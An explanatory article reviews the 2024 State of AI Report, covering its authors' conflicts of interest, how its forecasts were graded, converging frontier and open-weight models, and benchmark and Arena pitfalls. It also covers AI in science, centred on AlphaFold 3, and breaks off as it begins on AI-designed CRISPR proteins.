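# The State of AI Report 2024: converging frontier models, open weights, AI in science and the turn from safety to acceleration

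## What the report is, who made it and how its forecasts fared

The *State of AI Report* is a free slide deck on artificial intelligence that Nathan Benaich has published every year since 2018. Benaich runs Air Street Capital, a London venture capital firm that invests in young AI companies. The seventh edition came out on 10 October 2024 and has more than 200 slides.

In the *State of AI Report*, Benaich and Chalmers (2024) covered the year since the previous edition of 12 October 2023. They argued that rival companies' best models had become nearly equal, that freely downloadable models and Chinese models were catching up, and that AI was spreading from language into biology, mathematics and the physical sciences. They also described a "vibe-shift from safety to acceleration", in which companies that had warned of human extinction were now selling products.

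A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download, whether or not the developer publishes the data and code. Training compute is the computation a developer uses to set those numbers, and inference compute is the computation the finished model uses each time it answers.

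### Authors and method

The cover names only Benaich, but Alex Chalmers also has an author page and signs the closing note with him. Benaich has a PhD in cancer research from Cambridge. Chalmers, a history graduate, was Air Street's platform lead and had earlier advised big technology companies, start-ups and investors on policy and positioning. On the edition's official web page, *State of AI Report 2024*, Benaich (2024) asks readers to cite the work under his name and Air Street Capital's. On the *State of AI Report* reference page of July 2026, he lists himself as sole author since 2023, which does not fit the deck's author pages.

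The entrepreneur and investor Ian Hogarth wrote the report with Benaich from 2018 to 2022, but he is not listed as an author of the 2024 deck, although some accounts name him as its co-author. *Welcome to State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022) introduced their last joint edition. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced on 18 June 2023 that he would chair a new public body for AI safety research.

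The deck has five sections. Research covers technical breakthroughs, Industry covers commercial use and investment, and Politics covers regulation and the rivalry between states. The authors define Safety as finding and reducing catastrophic risks from future systems, but they also include present-day deepfake fraud in that section. Predictions contains ten forecasts for the next twelve months and grades for the previous ten.

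Most of the deck is commentary on selected papers, news stories and company figures. A typical slide opens with a claim of one or two sentences and supports it with a few points from one of these sources. One slide, for example, covers a finding by a team from Meta and MIT that deleting up to half of a language model's layers caused little loss on a question-answering benchmark. Benaich and Chalmers describe the deck as a compilation of "the most interesting things we've seen". A topic's absence is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened there, and the number of slides on a topic reflects how much it interested the two authors.

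They add some counts of their own, including Air Street Capital's Compute Index, which tracks the size of large computing clusters and how often AI research papers use each maker's chips. In 2024, 91% of AI papers used Nvidia chips, according to the title of a January 2025 episode from Benaich in *Air Street Press*, the firm's publication. Counting papers would miss chips used inside companies that publish little.

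Twelve people, including Anastasia Borovykh and Joe Spisak, reviewed the draft. The slide thanking them doesn't list their employers, so it doesn't show whether any of them worked for a company the report discusses.

### What the authors own

Air Street profits when AI companies rise in value, and it holds shares in some of the companies the report discusses. The authors disclose "a number of conflicts of interest" on slide 208 and refer readers to the firm's portfolio list for the names. The website also calls the report independent, by which Benaich means that no AI vendor or lab sponsors it, though Air Street still has a financial stake in the subject. When Hogarth took the government post, he agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that build foundation models (the large general models behind products like ChatGPT), but a fund manager who writes an annual survey faces no such requirement.

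Kahn (2020) reported in *Twitter and a Supercell billionaire are backing a new A.I.-focused venture capital* that top Google executives had invested in Air Street's first fund of $17 million. By March 2026 the firm had raised a third fund of $232 million, making it the largest venture firm in Europe with a single investing partner, according to Tech.eu's *Nathan Benaich's Air Street raises $232M Fund III* (2026).

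Profluent, a Californian company that designs proteins with AI, is the clearest conflict of interest. The 2024 edition presents its AI-designed gene editors as an advance, and Air Street had by then been a shareholder for more than a year and a half. Profluent (2023) announced on 26 January 2023 that Air Street had taken part in its $9 million seed round, led by Insight Partners. Work on the report led to the investment. In Air Street Press' *Scaling AI-first biology*, Benaich recounts finding a preprint by the researcher Ali Madani while preparing the 2021 edition, putting it on a slide and writing to him. Madani later founded Profluent, which became the largest position in Air Street's second fund, as Benaich wrote in Air Street Press' *Why Jeff Bezos backed Profluent's $106M bet on writing biology with AI*.

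The date is less certain for Wayve, a British self-driving company also featured in the 2024 deck. Air Street Capital lists Wayve among its notable holdings without saying when it invested, and Benaich (2026), in *State of AI Report 2026*, names it as one of his investments. An April 2024 copy of the deal tracker Parsers VC already included Wayve in the portfolio, with a date of 21 March 2022 that may only be when it was listed. F4 Fund's *Air Street Capital*, a machine-written profile, includes Wayve among the investments Benaich made privately or before Air Street. He very probably had the shares before October 2024, but the year he bought them is unconfirmed.

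The launch post shows how such interests can influence a conclusion. Benaich (2024) wrote in *Welcome to State of AI Report 2024* that the question of whether generative AI products could keep their users "has been answered definitively". His evidence was OpenAI's revenue and the everyday use of products from two start-ups, ElevenLabs and Synthesia, at Fortune 500 companies. Air Street lists both start-ups as holdings, but the post does not mention this.

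This financial interest doesn't make the slides wrong, and anyone can look up the published results they repeat. It matters more for which companies get a slide, and for verdicts that use words like "definitively".

### The ten forecasts

*State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025), published on 9 October 2025, graded the 2024 edition's forecasts. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) gives the score as 5/10. The verdicts and reasons below come from the scorecard in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026).

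| | Forecast of October 2024 | Verdict | The authors' reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A state invests $10 billion or more in a large US AI lab and sets off a national security review | Partial | State-backed projects such as Stargate UAE were infrastructure partnerships, not investments in a lab |
| 2 | Someone who cannot code single-handedly makes an app or website that goes viral | Hit | Formula Bot drew 100,000 visitors overnight and made $30,000 in three months |
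| 3 | Frontier labs meaningfully change how they collect data once cases start to reach trial | Hit | Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors; OpenAI's paid content deals |
| 4 | The EU AI Act starts out softer than expected because lawmakers fear they went too far | Partial | The Commission phased in duties and relied first on a voluntary code |
| 5 | An open-source rival beats OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning benchmarks | Hit | DeepSeek-R1 did so on three |
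| 6 | Challengers make no real dent in Nvidia's market position | Hit | Nvidia stayed dominant |
| 7 | Investment in humanoid robots trails off | Miss | It rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion |
| 8 | Apple's research speeds up the move to personal AI that runs on the device | Miss | Apple shipped such features, but its research did not drive the trend |
| 9 | A major machine learning conference or workshop accepts a paper generated by an "AI Scientist" | Hit | A workshop at the ICLR conference accepted one |
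| 10 | A video game built around generative AI becomes a breakout success | Miss | "Not yet" |

Over all editions, the authors have graded 69 forecasts and counted 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% counting only full hits, or 57% counting each partial as half a hit. With partials counted as half, the 2024 forecasts scored 60%. The 2025 forecasts scored 45%, with two hits, five partials and three misses.

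State of AI Report (2026), an audit of the report's own record, also breaks down the forecasts made up to 2024 by subject. They scored highest on industry (75%) and lowest on geopolitics and investment (38% each). Research, the subject with the most forecasts, scored 63%. The low investment score is a little surprising for a venture investor, but it is based on only four forecasts, too few to support a firm conclusion.

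### Do the grades hold up?

The State of AI Report openly grades its own forecasts. It publishes a reason for each verdict so that readers can dispute it. Two of the five forecasts from 2024 that it marked correct do not hold up when checked.

Formula Bot turns a written request into a spreadsheet formula. David Bressler, who worked in marketing analytics, built the website on Bubble, a tool for making web applications without programming. Both figures the report cites date from the site's launch. In No Code MBA's *Growing Excelformulabot to $30,000 in just 3 months*, Bressler reported passing $30,000 in the three months since launch. According to another No Code MBA article, the 100,000 visitors came on the night after an early post on Reddit. Popolizio, in *900K Users As A Bootstrapped Solopreneur*, dates the launch to September 2022, while Indie Hackers' *How to build a 1M product with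 no coding* dates it to the middle of that year. Bubble (2025) says Bressler built the site in 2023. Even the latest of these dates is well before October 2024.

So Benaich and Chalmers marked the forecast correct based on an event that was already over when they made it. Some other app may have met the condition in the right year, but the scorecard doesn't list one. They had also done this before. In October 2023 the report forecast that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's top hits of 2024. A year later Benaich and Chalmers marked this "YES" because it had "already happened last year", and added that another AI song had reached number 27 in Germany.

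The copyright forecast was that labs would change their practices after cases began to reach trial. The explanation for its score includes no trial. Anthropic's settlement ended a case without a verdict, and its payment compensated authors for past conduct, which is not a new way of collecting data. OpenAI's content deals fit the forecast better, but they began too early. The same State of AI Report scorecard counts a 2022 forecast as a hit because OpenAI had licensed Shutterstock's material for training by 2023. Under the report's rules, a forecast that is "directionally right but failed a specific condition" counts as a partial, and that seems the highest score the copyright forecast could receive.

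If the Formula Bot forecast gets no credit and the copyright forecast gets partial credit, the 2024 forecasts score three hits and three partial hits, or 45% instead of 60%. The score could be even lower, because the forecast about state investment required both a $10 billion stake in a lab and a security review, and the authors' reason for their grade shows neither.

The other three hits look sound. DeepSeek reported scores above o1's on the benchmarks in question. The AI Scientist paper passed workshop review before its makers withdrew it as planned, and the forecast required only acceptance. Nvidia stayed dominant, though that forecast predicted no change. The authors argue in their audit that their record shouldn't be compared with a coin flip, since most of their forecasts concern unlikely events, and that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". That is a fair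 defence of the difficult forecasts, such as the one on o1, but it does not cover Nvidia's dominance or the 2023 forecast that global AI governance would not get beyond voluntary commitments. The published forecasts also lack probabilities, so nobody can check whether the authors were right more often when they were more confident.

Some older grades are also generous. A 2021 forecast was that a small model would match the best accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, with a tenth of the parameters. The record then stood at 90.88% with 2.44 billion parameters. The model counted as a hit reached 89.53% with 475 million, so it was less accurate and about a fifth of the size. The audit also says that the authors never edit a forecast's wording after publication. Yet the scorecard notes that the 2024 deck "broadened" a 2023 forecast about a large AI company buying a maker of inference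 chips, so that building one would also count. The forecast was then graded a hit because Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were designing their own chips.

The report's authors also had money in some of the companies used as evidence for its grades. A 2020 forecast was graded correct because Recursion and Exscientia listed on the stock market, and a 2021 forecast because the AI company Adept was founded. Air Street Capital counts all three among its investments. The grades stand, since these events are a matter of public record.

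The scoring can also be strict. In 2018 the State of AI Report forecast that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become part of the trade war between the United States and China. The authors marked this a miss in 2019 and have not changed the verdict, even though chips were at the centre of US export controls by 2022. On the whole, the scorecard is a useful record because it gives reasons that readers can check, but its percentages are best read as an upper estimate.

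### Reception

The press liked the 2024 edition. In Fortune, Kahn (2024) called the series "magisterial" and led his article, *OpenAI's lead over other AI companies has largely vanished*, with the finding that rivals had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o. He noted that Benaich grades his own forecasts, and promised to revisit the new ones. The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarised the deck in *A Year of Contending Forces* and praised the authors for publishing forecasts and evaluating their own accuracy. It noted that they wrote from an investor's point of view, and wrongly named Hogarth as Benaich's co-author. Neither article discussed Air Street's holdings.

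A year later The Batch was less enthusiastic. In *The Year AI Went Industrial*, it reported that half of the 2024 forecasts had come true "more or less" by the forecasters' own assessment, and complained that the new ones for 2026 "mostly seem like matters of course". Its example was the forecast that AI agents would make more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales, which the forecasters graded a miss.

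## Converging frontier models and the advance of open-weight and Chinese models

In October 2024 Benaich and Chalmers reported that OpenAI's rivals had caught up with its standard chat models. For much of the previous year, GPT-4 had scored far above other models on benchmarks and public rankings. By the autumn, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 and xAI's Grok 2 had "all but eliminated this gap". On individual skills, models from the best-funded labs scored within a few points of each other and of OpenAI's newer GPT-4o.

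The State of AI Report 2024 attributes the convergence to labs building much the same thing. It describes only subtle differences between the models' architectures and suggests that their training data probably overlapped heavily. That overlap is plausible but hard to check, because none of these labs publishes its training data. The report also suggests that many of the remaining differences may have come from how people ran the tests. GPT-4o beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but apparently lost to it on the harder MMLU-Pro. But a real difference in ability could produce the same reversal if MMLU was too easy to show it.

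### The exception: o1

Four weeks before the report came out, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. The model uses this chain of thought to split the problem into steps, correct mistakes and change approach when one fails. OpenAI trained o1 to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Each token (a word or piece of a word) takes computation to write, so a longer chain of thought uses more inference compute.

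Benaich and Chalmers describe this as shifting compute from training to inference. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that accuracy improved with more compute at either stage. Its charts plot accuracy against compute on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain requires multiplying the compute.

The slide gives o1 a score of 83.83 on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, against 13.4 for GPT-4o. OpenAI reported 83.3 for o1, so 83.83 looks like a misprint. The slide also doesn't mention that both models' scores come from a majority vote, in which each model answered every question 64 times and OpenAI counted its most common answer. With one attempt per question, o1 scored 74.4 and GPT-4o 9.3, which is still a very large gap.

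A bigger problem is that the slide pairs this score with the price of a different model. The full o1, which was not yet available to the public, scored 83.3. The version on sale, o1-preview, scored 44.6 with one attempt and 56.7 with 64 attempts.

o1-preview cost $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, which the State of AI Report 2024 describes as three to four times the price of GPT-4o. The difference per answer could be much larger, because OpenAI also charges for o1-preview's hidden reasoning tokens. If o1-preview writes 5,000 hidden tokens and a visible answer of 500, the 5,500 tokens cost $0.33 at $60 per million. A 500-token answer from GPT-4o costs $0.0075 at $15 per million, so the o1-preview answer is 44 times as expensive. Most of the difference comes from the length of the reasoning, which varies with the question.

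OpenAI showed only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring that reasoning. Human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some writing and language tasks. Benaich and Chalmers noted that the model still played chess badly.

### The case for open-weight and Chinese models

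The report's main evidence for the advance of open-weight models was Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in July 2024. Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens using more than 16,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, and kept almost the same architecture as earlier Llama models. Benaich and Chalmers called it the first open model to close the gap with the proprietary frontier. Air Street Press (2024) wrote in its launch newsletter that "the open vs. proprietary gap appears to be no more".

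Later measurements support the slide's claim better than the newsletter's. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between each major open-weight release and the first public closed model that scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many benchmarks. Llama 3.1 405B, released on 23 July 2024, was 71 days behind, which dates the closed model to 13 May, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. By this measure, Llama had passed every earlier closed model and at best equalled GPT-4o. Llama was clearly behind GPT-4o on a four-benchmark average from the research firm SemiAnalysis, scoring 86 against 95.5. No open-weight model roughly matched GPT-4o on that average until DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024.

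Open weights are not the same as open source. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for models that come with their training data and code. Llama and most of its competitors do not. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Outsiders can run and modify such models but cannot search the training data for leaked test questions.

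Benaich and Chalmers made a more modest claim for Chinese models, placing the best of them level with the second tier of American frontier models and close to the top on some tasks, especially in mathematics and coding. US export controls limited the chips that Chinese labs could buy, but Benaich and Chalmers argued that the labs had learned to get more out of each one. They named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and 01.AI, and noted that Chinese labs were releasing open models partly to win users abroad.

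The two technical examples come from DeepSeek. The first, multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory a language model needs as it generates text. A model normally stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token so that it can refer back to that token. In long conversations, these lists take up a lot of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's method compresses each token's keys and values into one much shorter list and stores only that list.

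The other, mixture of experts, saves computation. The developer divides parts of the network into many smaller networks, or experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's later R1 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, about 6%, for each token. All 671 billion still have to be in memory, so the method saves much less memory than computation.

### What an Arena lead means

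Much of the evidence for convergence came from Arena, which in 2024 went by the name LMSYS Chatbot Arena. Users of this website enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings on a scale borrowed from chess. Leaving ties aside, a model that leads another by $D$ points should win a share of votes equal to

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

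A 50-point lead therefore means about 57% of votes, and a 100-point lead about 64%.

According to AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual survey from Stanford University, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one fell from 8.04% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. These are percentages of the models' Arena ratings, and they mean little because the rating scale has no natural zero. In February 2025 the ratings were 1,385 and 1,362. That 23-point lead means the closed model would win about 53% of votes. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave the point lead and the vote share unchanged, but the 1.70% would drop below 1%. The lead did shrink in points over the year. If the leader was rated about 1,250 in January 2024, its 8.04% lead was roughly 93 points, enough to win about 63% of votes.

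The AI Index also tracked the American lead over China on Arena, which fell from 9.26% to 1.70%. The gap between closed and open-weight models ended at the same figure because both comparisons used the same Google model and the same DeepSeek model, which was both Chinese and open-weight. Meta's best model had 1,269 points, 116 behind Google's. So by early 2025 the strongest evidence for open weights came from DeepSeek rather than Meta, the company Benaich and Chalmers had featured.

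The *State of AI Report 2024* raised the concern that people on Arena were voting for a writing style, because GPT-4o and the much smaller GPT-4o mini had received the same score and the small model ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of Arena's data, also found that companies could test many private versions of a model there without having to publish the results. Meta tested 27 in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10.

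Private testing can inflate a score through luck alone. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and chance moves each rating up or down by about 10 points. If it publishes only the best result, that rating will be about 20 points too high on average, nearly as much as the gap between Google and DeepSeek. The audit covers early 2025, so it doesn't show that private testing inflated the 2024 rankings, but it is a good reason not to read much into small leads.

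### Leaked questions and worn-out tests

Ordinary benchmarks have a different problem, which researchers call contamination. Test questions can leak into a model's training data, and the model may then score well because it has memorized the answers. Benaich and Chalmers asked whether this was making progress look greater than it was, and pointed to work by Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

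Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic questions. They kept the new set, GSM1k, private. To check that the two sets were equally hard, they gave people 15 minutes on each. People solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

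Some models nevertheless did up to 8% worse on it. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, as did some Llama models. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k questions word for word tended to drop more, which suggests memorisation. But GPT, Claude and Gemini showed little or no drop, so contamination is a poor explanation for the convergence of the leading closed labs, at least in arithmetic. It is a more serious worry for the open-weight claim, although the tests ended before Llama 3.1 came out.

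Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once the best ones score close to the maximum. The AI Index found that the American lead over China on MMLU fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. It fell from 24.3 to 1.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 31.6 to 3.7 on the coding test HumanEval. The lead fell less, from 13.5 to 8.1, on MMMU, which combines text with images and on which the best model still scored only 78.2%. Scores near the maximum probably explain part of the apparent convergence on the other three tests, though Chinese models may also have been weaker with images.

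Errors in the questions further lower the highest score a model can be expected to reach. A University of Edinburgh team found mistakes in 57% of the MMLU virology questions it checked, Benaich and Chalmers reported. The AI Index also relied on scores that companies published about themselves. Its figures are good evidence that the gaps shrank in 2024, but they only weakly support the claim that the gaps had nearly vanished.

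### DeepSeek-R1 against o1

OpenAI's advantage in reasoning shrank next. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that, like o1, writes a long chain of thought. The release fulfilled the report's forecast about o1. The technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compares R1 with the December 2024 version of o1 on ten benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
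| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming problems | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| DROP | Reasoning over a text | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| AIME 2024 | Harder competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Codeforces (percentile) | Programming contests | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
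| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 beat o1 on five benchmarks and lost on five. It won by at most 2.5 points, but lost by 8.4 points on Aider-Polyglot and 16.9 on SimpleQA. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because the model was hard to access from China, so the two companies may have tested somewhat differently.

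The LiveCodeBench win is the most convincing because the benchmark's problems date from August 2024 onwards, after the July 2024 cutoff of the training data for R1's base model. DeepSeek had searched its training data for matching passages, but acknowledged that the search could not catch reworded questions and that older benchmarks might be contaminated.

R1 roughly equalled o1 at mathematics and contest programming but was well behind in factual knowledge. Raschka's index again gives a lower estimate of R1. It puts the model 130 days behind, counting from the release of o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and o1-preview was weaker than the version of o1 in DeepSeek's table. OpenAI had also announced its stronger o3 model a month before R1 appeared.

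### The gap in 2026

By the 2026 edition of the *State of AI Report*, Benaich was describing the frontier as a race between three labs. The four companies on the 2024 slide had not stayed level, but no lab had regained a lead like GPT-4's. Open-weight models remained a few months behind, though Raschka's figures show that the gap varied from release to release.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights public | Days behind at release |
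|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | December 2026 | 175 |

These lags are measured on release day, when they are smallest. By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It scored 337 on the index, against 368 for the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323. The leading open-weight model was now Chinese, about three months ahead of the best American one. Raschka also notes that the labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag longer.

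Other estimates of the lag range from four to ten months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026 on its own combined index. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks models can complete, measured in human working time. That length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means the best closed model could complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model could.

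The gap looks wider on tests that developers cannot see. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Contamination could explain the difference, as could developers tuning their models to well-known tests. The private tests may also happen to cover skills that open models lack. Cybersecurity could be one such skill, since Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a larger gap there than Epoch AI's overall average. The shorter estimates are therefore probably too low for work that doesn't resemble a familiar benchmark.

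Open-weight models have stayed within reach of closed models but haven't closed the gap for good. The newsletter Interconnects AI calls this "perpetual catch-up", because open-weight models make a task much cheaper once they can do it, but by then closed models can do something more valuable. The launch newsletter's claim that the gap was "no more" described a brief high point for open-weight models in the summer of 2024.

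### Chips

Chinese labs have stayed this close with far less computing power. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images and inferred which chips it holds from Huawei's chip sales. They put its computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about five times what Meta used to train Llama 3.1, but about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They expect the site to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

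Chip production points in the same direction as the comparison of two sites, which cannot by itself give the ratio between the two countries. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, projected that Huawei would produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia.

Benaich and Chalmers argue that scarcity taught Chinese labs to be efficient, which explains at least some of why their models are only slightly behind when their chips are far behind. Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, may explain more. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) lists a crackdown on distillation and export controls among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Such a crackdown would set back labs that rely on distillation, but it wouldn't undo gains from efficient design.

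## AI in science: the report's examples and what followed

Benaich and Chalmers argued in October 2024 that the methods behind language models were starting to work on proteins, materials, weather, brain activity and mathematics. In the two days before their report came out, John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics for early work on neural networks, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the chemistry prize for AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Benaich and Chalmers took the prizes as a sign that AI had "truly come of age", both as a science and as a tool for other sciences.

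Some of the report's examples were early research tools. MACE-MP-0 estimates the forces between atoms in a material, which otherwise takes slow quantum calculations. BrainLM, trained on 6,700 hours of brain scans, can predict traits such as age and anxiety. Other work had already helped a man with the motor neurone disease ALS. Electrodes in his brain let software turn his attempted speech into words. At first, it was 99.6% accurate with a vocabulary of only 50 words.

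### How AlphaFold 3 builds a structure

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so chemists want to know how the two fit together. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. It predicts the structures that proteins form with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs.

The model works in two stages, as Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, explain. The first stage builds a table with an entry for every pair of units in the complex, such as two amino acids, or an amino acid and one atom of a drug. Each entry holds what the network has worked out about how the two units relate. The second stage, a diffusion module, uses the table to place the atoms. During training, the researchers add random noise to the true positions $x$, giving

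$$\tilde{x} = x + \sigma\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength. The network then has to recover $x$. When the noise is weak, it learns local details such as bond lengths, and when the noise is strong, it learns the overall shape. To predict a new structure, the model starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step.

AlphaFold2 instead placed each amino acid as a unit with its own orientation. Its design also guaranteed that rotating a structure would not change how the model treated it. Mathematically, a network $f$ has this property, called equivariance, if

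$$f(Rx + t) = Rf(x) + t$$

for every rotation $R$ and shift $t$. AlphaFold 3 has no such guarantee and learns the symmetry from randomly rotated and shifted examples. The change made the model simpler and more general, because orientations defined for amino acids don't suit an arbitrary drug molecule, whereas plain atom coordinates suit anything.

Benaich and Chalmers discussed this under the title "The Bitter Lesson", the idea that general methods with enough computation beat built-in expert knowledge. The evidence supports a weaker claim. Abramson and colleagues had found that removing most of AlphaFold2's geometric machinery reduced its accuracy only slightly, which shows that the machinery was dispensable but not that removing it improved predictions. Benaich and Chalmers themselves expected academic groups to keep equivariance for a while because it makes training much more efficient.

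Diffusion also meant that the model could invent neat structure in parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. The developers reduced this problem by also training it on older AlphaFold predictions, in which such regions appear as long loose loops. AlphaFold 3 also predicts a single static shape, although real proteins move. The protein cereblon, for example, is open on its own and closed when a drug binds to it, but the model predicted the closed form in both cases.

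### Did it beat conventional docking?

Docking means predicting how a small molecule sits in a protein. Abramson and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 on 428 structures. They counted a prediction as correct if the molecule's atoms were typically within 2 ångströms of their true positions, a little more than the length of a chemical bond. AlphaFold 3 succeeded in 76% of cases and the conventional program AutoDock Vina in 52%, even though Vina used the protein's solved structure and AlphaFold 3 used only its sequence.

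Trott (2024), Vina's creator, pointed out in *I'm a bit skeptical of AlphaFold 3* that chemists often study molecules similar to ones they already know, which fills public databases with near-duplicates. If every entry in a dataset appears twice and a researcher sets aside a random quarter for testing, a model that has only memorised the other three quarters will do well on about 75% of the test. Most of AlphaFold 3's test proteins had a near-identical relative in the training data, although the developers had excluded the test structures themselves. AlphaFold 3 did win on these structures, but the test is weak evidence of how it performs on unfamiliar proteins and molecules, which matter most in the search for new drugs.

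Trott also thought 52% seemed low for Vina. Benaich and Chalmers reported that the company Inductive Bio had outperformed AlphaFold 3 with a slightly more advanced conventional pipeline. The comparison probably favoured the conventional pipeline, since docking programs normally start from a solved protein structure. Still, the result suggests that AlphaFold 3's large lead was partly due to a weak baseline.

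On their slide about poor testing in biology, they also warned about physically impossible predictions. *PoseBusters* (Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane, 2023) compared five deep-learning docking methods with the conventional programs Vina and Gold. It measured each prediction's distance from the true position and checked whether bonds had plausible lengths, whether rings that should be flat were flat and whether the molecule overlapped the protein. On a familiar test set, the deep-learning method DiffDock scored best by distance alone, but Gold and Vina did better once the physical checks were included. On 308 newer complexes that the deep-learning methods had not trained on, the conventional programs did better even by distance alone.

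The later AlphaFold 3 did much better on a version of the same benchmark, but 4.4% of its predictions still had the wrong chirality, so part of the molecule was a mirror image of the real one. It also sometimes made atoms overlap. *PoseX*, a benchmark published in 2026, found that AI methods beat physics-based ones at cross-docking, in which the program fits a molecule into a protein structure that researchers solved with a different molecule. This is closer to real drug discovery than putting a molecule back into the structure it came from. The warning of October 2024 was fair at the time, but it no longer describes the field's best methods.

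### The dispute over the code

Outsiders struggled to settle such questions in 2024 because Google DeepMind had not released the AlphaFold 3 program. Roland Dunbrack, who reviewed the paper for Nature, repeatedly asked for the code and didn't get it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). He and other scientists protested in an open letter. Researchers could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website that allowed ten predictions a day and limited which small molecules they could enter, so they could not test its central claim about new drug-like molecules. Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied that the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code, for reasons that can include biosecurity, and that this paper came with pseudocode, a step-by-step description of the algorithms. The scientists who signed the letter said it would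 take months to turn the pseudocode into a working program.

Benaich and Chalmers described a race to build substitutes for AlphaFold 3, including Baidu's HelixFold3 and Chai-1 from the start-up Chai Discovery, and wondered whether competition would make DeepMind release the original sooner. DeepMind released it on 11 November 2024, a month after their report. It had already promised in May to do so within six months, so the protest probably mattered more than the substitutes. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, noted that the licence barred commercial use and that researchers had to apply for the model's parameters. Drug companies therefore still needed an alternative. Developers have since produced several, including OpenFold3, which is described in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*.

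### OpenCRISPR-1 and drugs in trials

Bacteria defend themselves against viruses with CRISPR systems, in which a protein such as Cas9 cuts DNA at the site a strand of RNA specifies. Biologists use the same proteins to edit genes. Profluent, in which Air Street holds shares, wanted to use a language model to design new CRISPR proteins.

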